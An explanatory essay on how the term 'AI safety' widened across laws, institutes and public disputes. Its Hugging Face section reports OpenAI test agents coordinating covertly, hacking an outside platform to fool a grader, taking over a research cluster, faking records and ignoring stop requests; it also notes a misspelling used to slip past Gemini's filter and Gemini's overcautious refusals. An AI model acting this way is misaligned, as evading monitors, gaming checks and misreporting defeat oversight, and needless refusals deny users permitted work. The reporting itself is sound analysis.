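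A *safety case* then brings the evidence together in a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The method is older than AI safety. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Anthropic's August report uses a similar structure for its argument about misaligned models, which consists of eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did.

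A chain like this can make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that a model has dangerous aims, a one in ten chance that such a model gets through testing, and a one in ten chance that it then gets past the monitors. The combined chance is one in 2,000. But a model that can fool the tests can probably fool the monitors too. If it gets past them half the time, the combined chance rises to one in 400. The elevator's two door sensors had the same problem, but an engineer can measure how often one electrical fault disables both.

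The table follows both kinds of threat through the five steps.

| Step | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat model** | Someone with some training in biology wants to make a pathogen | An agent with access to its developer's code disables the software that monitors it |
| **Test** | Do people make better plans with the model than with the internet alone? | Can the agent do a forbidden task without a monitor noticing? |
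| **Threshold** | Significant help toward a weapon | Enough skill to evade the usual monitoring |
| **Safeguard** | Filters, checks on customers, protection against theft | Isolation, monitoring, human approval |
| **Weak point of the safety case** | Attackers may find a request that the filter misses | The model may behave better when it recognizes a test |

### Extinction becomes a public subject

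Until 2023, few people outside a small field discussed any of this. In March of that year, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, but on May 30 all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, as did Hinton and hundreds of other researchers and public figures. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

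The statement gave no probability, mechanism or policy, and its brevity made it easy to sign. Both people who wanted to halt AI development and people racing to build more powerful systems could agree with it. It showed that many leading experts took the risk of extinction seriously, which was news to most people, but it couldn't show that they were right. Critics objected that it distracted from harms already happening.

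In November 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate and unintentional harm roughly correspond to misuse and loss of control.

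The summit also led to a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the extinction statement. The latest edition (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced abilities. It groups these risks into misuse (crime and fraud using generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. The first full edition, from January 2025, also had sections on bias, privacy and copyright. The newer report is therefore closer to catastrophic-risk safety, although it still covers job losses, which are not catastrophic in the Bletchley declaration's sense.

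### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California came close to turning these ideas into law in 2024. Its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of comparable harm, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Developers of open-weight models worried that they would be responsible for what other people did with modified copies.

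Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a rule based on cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That objection makes sense in product safety, since a camera, for example, is far more dangerous in an elevator door than in a doorbell. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that can help design a weapon, because someone could use it for that from any laptop.

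Newsom ordered an expert report, which called for companies to be open about how they develop models and for whistleblowers to be protected, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or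 evading the control of its developer or user.

That threshold is far below extinction, and a typical airliner carries more than 50 people. But the definition excludes most of the harm in the chatbot lawsuits. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes, the deaths wouldn't qualify, because they didn't happen in a single incident and encouraging suicide isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. A pathogen that killed 51 people would qualify if a frontier model had given expert-level help in making it.

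SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which Brookings estimates at roughly five to eight companies. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. SB 1047 would have required them to hold back a dangerous model, but SB 53 doesn't. An earlier draft of SB 53 included outside audits from 2030 and a threshold of 100 people, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

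New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amended version adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and its $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model's deception can be such an incident even if it harms no one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer must report the deception if the model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it didn't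 occur in a test designed to provoke it.

These laws mostly rely on developers to describe their own risks honestly. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its published plan, but judging whether the plan is good enough requires the agreed methods that Cotra says are missing.

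### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious publicly known loss of control so far began with a dangerous-capability test. In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that none of them had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some tried increasingly risky ways to cheat.

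OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On July 8 one of them left a request for help in an internal software library, where other agents could read it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

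Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. By its own account, one team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the library, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. An alarm on July 19 led to the discovery. By then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says it found the link to Hugging Face on its own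 on July 20, but California's lawsuit alleges otherwise. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion four days earlier.

The incident shows that AI agents can escape their developer's control for days, in large groups, without anyone directing them to. It also fits predictions made long before such agents existed. *Concrete Problems* described a cleaning robot that switches off its vision, and these agents similarly tried to tamper with their grader instead of solving the tasks. In some of their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was probably unauthorized, and they continued anyway. At least 7 percent of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries. The fakes they found were small experiments, and the agents mostly wanted to fool the automated grader and only rarely people. Still, monitoring depends on accurate records, so the faked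 entries weaken any safety case that relies on monitoring.

The incident is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Nobody died, and the agents were trying to get a better test score. OpenAI had asked them to hack software, given many of them a task that may have been impossible, and weakened the usual safeguards. The swarm was also disorganized, and agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

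The outside investigation couldn't determine how much worse things might have become. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, although the agents had used such message boards since May. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and no access to the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. The logs were enormous, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent, to get through them, and they acknowledge it may have misled them.

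Near misses can still partly make up for the missing track record. Suppose that before July someone saw a 2 percent chance that systems like these would cause a catastrophe within ten years. If such a break-in is four times as likely when that prediction is right as when it is wrong, the estimate should rise to about 7.5 percent. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, because impossible tasks and weak safeguards would have led to trouble anyway, the estimate should rise to 2.4 percent. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which suggests something closer to the first case. Answers to the three questions that the investigation left out would help to decide between the two.

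### Low risk, for now

Anthropic's August report, published the following month, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed.

METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's February models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe through automated research, but it found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

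In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk from misaligned models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

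Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. An outside group can find gaps in a company's argument by reading it, but not evidence that the company failed to collect.

The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. A somewhat more capable successor to a model with good values or strong safeguards may be safe too, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each new model needs a new argument, and capabilities are rising fast. In November, METR, with much more access to Anthropic's data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but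 thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

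## How governments and companies put the four under one heading

METR is a private group and sees only what a developer agrees to show it. Governments wanted their own testers, and in November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI). Officials asked both institutes to study biased answers as well as weapons. Officials had already spent months writing all four kinds of work into the same documents, though they kept changing what "safety" covered.

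### One list for the testers

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies promised to *red-team* their new models, which means having people attack a system to find its faults. The list of risks to look for starts with help in making biological, chemical or radiological weapons, followed by hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and finally "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

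Bias comes up again under trust, where the companies promised to research discrimination and, in a single sentence, to empower "trust and safety teams", advance "AI safety research" and protect children. The testing promise covered only generative models more powerful than the best ones then available, such as GPT-4, so a company could have kept it without checking the software that screens its job applicants.

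When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a document that treated false statements, hateful content, stereotypes, help with weapons and power-seeking behavior all as safety challenges.

### Eight principles and a definition

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It sets out eight principles, and the first is that AI "must be safe and secure". The dangers named under that principle concern biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and national security. Civil rights, consumer protection and workers each have a separate principle, so the list keeps safety and fairness apart. Wang reads safety in the order as covering everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity, which is a fair description of the order as a whole, since its title begins with "Safe".

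The order joined the two again in its definition of red-teaming, which covers testing for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behavior and possible misuse. The definition mattered because the order required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, probably more than any company had used by then. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Bias was not on that interim list, but NIST could have added it through the guidance.

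NIST separated its terms more clearly than the other organizations did. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is safety, in roughly the sense that engineers use, and fairness and privacy are listed separately. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that combines much of the same material as the other documents, but calls it "risk" instead of "safety". The profile lists 12 risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, hateful content, harmful bias and copyright violations. It has no category for loss of control.

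The new American institute was part of NIST, and one of its jobs was to support the use of the framework, according to Fierce Network's *NIST seeks collaborators for consortium supporting AI safety*. The institute was named after safety, one of the framework's seven characteristics, but it promoted all seven.

### Bletchley and the two institutes

British officials were also inconsistent. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley Park meeting, defines AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether physical, psychological or economic, which covers almost anything that can go wrong with AI. But the officials limited the summit mainly to misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international talks and to each country's policy. In the same month, they published the UK government's *Emerging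 Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which covers "societal harms" alongside misuse and loss of control.

The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, groups individual risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms come first and include unreliable information, disruption of work, and bias. In this scheme, a chatbot that recommends a toxic substance as medicine is an example of unreliable information, although a product-safety engineer would call it a poisoning hazard. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who worry about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of such fears. The paper carries a disclaimer that it is not government policy.

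On November 2, the summit's last day, Britain launched its institute. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for the first tests: abilities that would help criminals or terrorists, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts include psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased answers and systemic discrimination. The institute would concentrate on the most advanced systems, and it would not regulate companies or certify any system as "safe".

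Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the American institute a day earlier at the US embassy in London. A White House note to reporters listed "Defining AI Safety" among the goals of her speech (The American Presidency Project, 2023). In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with cyberattacks and AI-made bioweapons, and agreed that these "existential threats" demanded global action. She then described an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm and a young father who is imprisoned because of biased face recognition, and asked whether that was not existential for them. She concluded that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

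The speech was effective because it made listeners think about particular people. It also used "existential" to mean any disaster in a person's life, which left no separate word for the end of humanity.

The American institute's tasks covered as wide a range as the speech. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists standards for testing models, the authentication of AI-generated content, privacy, and the reduction of algorithmic discrimination. The institute also recruited outside organizations to a consortium, and the American Economic Association sent economists a list of 20 kinds of contribution the institute wanted. The list has separate items for "AI Safety", "Responsible AI", "AI Fairness" and "Workforce skills", so AI safety was one specialty among many in the consortium. By May 2024 the institute's strategy covered risks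 to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

The table shows where officials put each kind of work.

| | Product safety | Content safety | Fairness work | Catastrophic-risk safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US voluntary commitments** | A general duty to make products safe | Labels for AI-made pictures and sound, under "trust" | Under both "safety" and "trust" | Under "safety" |
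| **Executive Order 14110** | A separate principle on consumers | Labels for AI-made content, under "safe and secure" | A separate principle on civil rights, and part of red-teaming | Under "safe and secure" |
| **Introduction to Bletchley** | Within the definition, but not a focus | Misinformation left to other talks | Left to other talks | The main focus |
| **UK institute** | Psychological effects, under "societal impacts" | Disinformation campaigns, under "dual-use capabilities" | Under "societal impacts" | Two of the four test areas |
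| **US institute** | Risks to public safety | Authentication of AI-made content | Algorithmic discrimination | Risks to national security |

### Why it happened

General-purpose models made some merging of the four meanings almost unavoidable. An elevator camera, a social network, a hiring filter and an imagined superintelligence have different makers and experts. But one company could sell the hypothetical chatbot that failed in all four ways, and a government inspecting it would naturally send one team.

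Fearnley and Habli distinguish *horizontal* creep, in which a word takes in new kinds of harm, from *vertical* creep, in which it takes in milder ones. The word "safety" expanded horizontally to cover systemic injustice and extinction, and vertically to cover lesser effects on mental wellbeing. They also think the technology drove much of the change. AI systems had begun to produce or enlarge harms that older machines couldn't, such as deepfakes, and people needed a word for preventing them. Fearnley and Habli mention another cause from the research on concept creep, that political actors sometimes stretch a word to make a problem seem more serious. Harris's use of "existential" is a plausible example.

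The same methods also worked on several problems. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4 included specialists in fairness, content moderation, biological risk and alignment. They could all attack the same model by typing requests into it, and OpenAI could use much the same training to discourage the bad answers they found. A company already paying for such testing could add another topic at little extra cost.

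This overlap is limited because discrimination often shows up only in averages, whereas a single answer with usable steps toward a pathogen is enough to show a red team that something is wrong. Suppose a model offers interviews to 50 percent of the applicants in one group and 47.9 percent of equally qualified applicants in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard, an auditor needs nearly 9,000 applications from each group. A red team that spends a week trying to provoke offensive answers will almost certainly miss it. Including "discriminatory outputs" in the definition of red-teaming therefore covered bias that a single reply can reveal, but left out much of what fairness researchers study.

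The term's vagueness was also politically useful. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different communities can work on together even though each understands it differently. In the speech announcing the American institute, Harris also said that ten foundations had committed $200 million to goals such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. People who feared bioweapons and people who fought biased software could both find something to support. Officials did not say they were building a coalition, so the motive is an inference, but they plainly wanted both groups' support.

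Companies had their own practical reason to group the four together, since they already employed trust and safety staff who knew how to write rules, test for violations and respond to complaints. By March 2024 Google had moved 90 percent of its Responsible Innovation Team into Trust and Safety, according to a company spokesman whom Albergotti cites from *Wired*. The team, which had reviewed projects against Google's published AI principles, now belonged to a department that mainly worked to stop abuse of Google's services. The two groups needed some of the same tools, since a biased answer and a hateful one may come from the same training data. But a process for finding violations isn't well suited to questions such as whether Google should build a product at all.

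### The argument of March 2024

On March 5, 2024, a committee that advised the White House held a public meeting to "examine the concept of 'AI safety'" (National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2024)). Albergotti reported on the meeting three days later and quoted people on both sides of the question. None of the four people he quoted by name was among the 15 experts the committee thanked for its briefings.

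Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI give fair loans. He argued that people think better about different problems when they keep them separate. He also said that most people who worked on bias scorned the risk of extinction, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for work to prevent it "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

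Anthony Aguirre ran the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a pause. He said people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and people worried about open-source models should talk about those. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, thought the confusion over "AI safety" was deliberate. He said it helped "people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that these people were good at working within bureaucracies.

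Albergotti largely agreed with the critics. He compared a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety inspectorate that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. The comparison fits a regulator, and the United States does give workplace injuries and job discrimination to different agencies. It fits the new institute less well, because the institute would study and test models without running the policies that followed. Few experts have access to unreleased models, so it can make sense for those who do to check several things while they have access.

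Alondra Nelson replied that the critics were wrong about the history, because the broad idea of safety came first. Academic researchers had used it when they first defined the problem of safe algorithms, she said, and so had the trust and safety teams at technology companies that built on their work. The British institute had then tried to narrow it to technical questions about future advanced systems. Harris's speech had confirmed the American view, so a broad definition was consistent with existing policy.

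### Who was right about the history

Nelson's account fits the American government. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose development she led, covered discrimination a year before Bletchley, and the voluntary commitments and Harris's speech later covered it too. The executive order supports her account less well because it lists civil rights as a separate principle from safety, as the Blueprint had.

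Nelson gave young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers as examples of what Harris's speech covered. Harris did define safety broadly, but she mentioned none of these. The executive order does warn against fraud and "undue worker surveillance", so Nelson may have been thinking of the administration's policy as a whole.

Nelson's charge against Britain is half right. The organizers of the Bletchley summit did set bias and misinformation aside, after defining AI safety broadly enough to include both, but the UK AI Safety Institute did not. Its founding paper makes societal impacts a separate area of testing, proposes tools for finding bias in training data, and plans "sociotechnical" evaluations, the approach that she and Lazar had called for in *Science*. The institute also planned to study both the most advanced systems of the day and future ones.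 These plans had been public for four months when Nelson made her comment in March 2024. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also names societal impacts as a key area of risk.

Britain did narrow safety in another way, by concentrating on the most capable models. An ordinary hiring filter would fall outside the institute's main focus however badly it discriminated. The algorithm in Harris's example, which led to an old man losing his health coverage, would probably fall outside it too. The American voluntary commitments on testing also focused on the most capable models, so Nelson's own side had done some of this narrowing before the British institute existed.

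The critics had a stronger case about the phrase itself, which came from people worried about catastrophe. But Yudkowsky's guess about sabotage doesn't explain how its meaning widened. Those same people had begun widening it around 2015 and 2016, partly to look respectable. Some fairness researchers, including Chen, had refused to use the word "safety". Harris and the two institutes also kept catastrophe when they added bias.

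Solana's charge of deliberate confusion is also hard to reconcile with the documents. The executive order openly states a separate principle on equity, so there was no need to hide the subject under safety. His complaint does fit the voluntary commitments, which list discrimination and self-replicating models together as dangers without explaining what they have in common.

### The committee's answer and a warning

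In May, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee adopted the broad meaning. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) states that "AI safety is expansive" and includes bias and discrimination as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes. The committee urged the American institute to work on all of these, and on simple automated systems as well as frontier models. Its members came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, from universities, from the labor federation AFL-CIO and from Data & Society, the research institute where Chen worked.

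The committee's best example was a self-driving car that fails to recognize people with darker skin as pedestrians. Product safety and fairness can't be separated in that case, because the unequal error causes the injury. The committee also pointed to the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the accident at Three Mile Island, both of which involved failures of organizations as well as equipment. It cited a finding that 86 percent of generative AI evaluations assessed what a system could do, while few examined how people used it or how it affected society.

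These are good reasons to test for more than one kind of harm, but they don't show that all the tests belong under one name or in one institute. The committee warned that a narrow view would give "an incomplete view of safe AI systems", but it did not answer Yudkowsky and Aguirre's objection. They wanted the government to call work on biased loans something else, and had not proposed that it ignore the problem.

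It also did not mention a political danger that an unnamed attendee of the March meeting had described to Albergotti. The attendee worried that the broad definition grouped content moderation, which is inherently political, with work that was not, such as reducing the risk of bioweapons. AI safety might then come to mean what conservatives called "woke AI". Albergotti himself added that combining them would expose both to toxic politics and make each less likely to succeed. There is no evidence that anyone raised this with the officials in the meeting, but his article was public two months before the committee made its recommendation.

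A hypothetical vote shows how this could happen. Suppose that of 100 legislators, 40 would fund an institute to test for bioweapons whether or not it also tested for bias, 15 would fund it only if it did, and ten only if it didn't. The broad institute would get 55 votes and the narrow one 50, so the founders have a good reason to include bias testing. Then bias testing becomes a partisan issue, and ten of the 40 decide they won't fund an institute that does it. Although no legislator has changed their mind about bioweapons, the broad institute now gets only 45 votes and loses its funding, including the money for bioweapons testing.

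## The argument that AI safety is censorship

When the attendee worried in March 2024 that AI safety would come to mean "woke AI", the shift had already begun. Elon Musk had called politically cautious chatbots a deadly danger in December 2022, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had warned about "thought police" in June 2023. Republican investigators in the House of Representatives made the complaint in a staff report in December 2024.

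None of these texts contains the whole argument. Assembled from all of them, it goes roughly like this:

1. Officials and activists used the language of safety to press social networks into suppressing lawful speech.
2. Chatbots will matter more than social networks did, because people will get much of their information through them.
3. The same kinds of people now apply the same ideas, such as "hate speech", "misinformation" and "bias", to chatbots.
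4. Rules against terrible speech expand until they cover ordinary opinions.
5. Chatbots already lean left and refuse requests unevenly.
6. Government programs for AI safety, including voluntary commitments and tests before release, let officials press AI companies as they pressed social networks.
7. Therefore AI safety is censorship, or will become censorship.

The evidence about social networks is strong, and so is the evidence that chatbots have leaned left. The conclusion is much weaker, because "safety" also covers hacking tests and bioweapons there, while in most of the premises it means only content moderation.

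### Andreessen's essay and his list of enemies

Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and sits on Meta's board. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the firm's website on June 6, 2023, takes up five common fears about AI and dismisses four of them. One of the four is that AI will ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen writes that he closely watched the social media "trust and safety" wars, and that the same demands are now moving to AI.

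He accepts that any system that produces speech will have restrictions, since every country bans some content and almost every society rules out child pornography and incitement to violence. But he objects that once a company can remove even obviously terrible material, agencies and pressure groups demand that it remove more, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability". He also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would make the rules about its speech far more important than those of any social network.

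Gordon (2023) observed in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen's essay didn't cite a single case of AI censorship going too far, though examples did exist. Three months earlier, *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’* (Daniel, 2023) had covered complaints that ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but would write one praising Joe Biden.

The essay's own exceptions weaken the claim that the slope is inevitable. Gordon notes that Andreessen praised Twitter, which had dropped many of its moderation rules after Musk bought it. If a new owner can loosen the rules, the slope is only a tendency. Britain's government also narrowed its online safety bill in 2022 by dropping the "legal but harmful" duties. It would be easier to argue that companies that fear scandal tend to add rules, and that hardly anyone lobbies them to remove any. Most of Andreessen's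 argument would still hold.

Andreessen's terminology is surprising given what came later. He writes that people who feared AI would kill everyone used the term "AI safety", and that people who worried about social harms used the newer term "AI alignment". Most researchers didn't use "alignment" in that sense. In a passage that a commenter quotes under Mowshowitz's *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), Yudkowsky called alignment "the name of the field worth saving", though he complained that it, too, had come to mean systems that scold users. But Andreessen was right that there were two groups and that the older one resented losing its name. His complaint about censorship was therefore about what he called alignment. He responded to the fear of extinction with a different argument, that AI is only mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive.

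He accepts one fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and his examples include making a bioweapon and hacking the Pentagon. He wants governments to enforce existing criminal laws and use AI for defense, without restricting the models. Tests of dangerous capabilities would fit that plan quite well, since defenders need to know what attackers' tools can do.

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October, no longer made this distinction. It blamed a list of ideas for six decades of demoralization. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* quotes the list, which includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". All of these can slow down or restrict a technology business. That similarity matters to an investor, because a content rule, a bias audit and a pathogen test can all delay a product, but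 it isn't a reason to think that they all suppress speech. Axios also pointed out that Andreessen's own firm has a written code of ethics and that Meta employs a large trust and safety workforce.

### Musk's version of safety

Musk still used the word "safety", but he associated it with truth and curiosity rather than programmed morality. In a December 2022 tweet that TIME quoted the following March, he equated training AI to be "woke" with training it to lie. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a ChatGPT rival called TruthGPT, because an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported that he also called himself a "big fan" of regulating AI in that interview. Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* reported that when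 his company xAI launched in July, he suggested that curiosity would make an AI safer than programmed morality would.

At a conference in May 2024, Elon Musk explicitly linked AI safety to truth-seeking, saying that he had thought about AI safety for a very long time and wanted "a maximum truth-seeking AI" (quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview*). In Axios' *Musk* (2024), he adds that an AI should say what it believes to be true even if that is politically incorrect. Later that month, he said that an AI that had learned to avoid misgendering people at all costs might decide to destroy all humans, since that would make misgendering impossible (quoted in Business Today's *Elon Musk's truth-seeking AI* (2024)).

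This is Bostrom's paperclip story, except that the system's goal is good manners instead of making paperclips. Musk assumes that a powerful system could pursue a badly chosen goal to a lethal extreme, an idea Andreessen calls superstition. The two men took the same side in the argument about chatbots but disagreed completely about whether AI might kill everyone.

Musk combines two claims. The first is that honest systems are safer. Most safety researchers would agree, because a developer can't monitor a system that misreports what it is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, faked some of their records. The second is that removing limits on offensive speech makes a system more honest. That doesn't follow, since a chatbot can be both offensive and wrong. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a set of instructions,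 including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

By June 2024, Axios was describing Musk as the leader of an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing guardrails against racism, antisemitism and other offensive speech. It also noted that he had restricted users of his social network who criticized him or his companies.

### The Gemini pictures

The most memorable evidence for this argument came from Google's Gemini chatbot, which began letting users generate pictures of people at the beginning of February 2024. About three weeks later, strange results began to spread on X. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that Gemini drew Black founding fathers and a female pope, and showed gay couples to people who had asked for straight ones. One user asked for a German soldier of 1943, deliberately misspelling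 "soldier" to get past a filter that blocked Nazi imagery. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people* (2024) describes the resulting pictures of Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms.

Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people. Mowshowitz reports that it sometimes told users such a request was harmful, while it readily drew people of other races. In its text answers, Gemini wouldn't say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more damage to society. It also said it would not misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Musk called this "extremely alarming", but the Daily Dot found that his own chatbot, Grok, gave the same kind of answer.

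Google admitted on Wednesday, February 21 that the pictures were "missing the mark", stopped generating pictures of people on Thursday and published an explanation on Friday. The following Tuesday its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more red-teaming. Google brought back pictures of people in August, starting with paying users.

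Gemini's language model turned the user's request into a description and passed it to a separate image model, Imagen 2. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explains that Gemini rewrote requests at this step to make the people in the pictures more diverse, as OpenAI's image generator had also done. The purpose was sensible, because Google has users all over the world and image models copy the stereotypes in their training pictures. A plain request for a chief executive, for example, tends to produce a white man.

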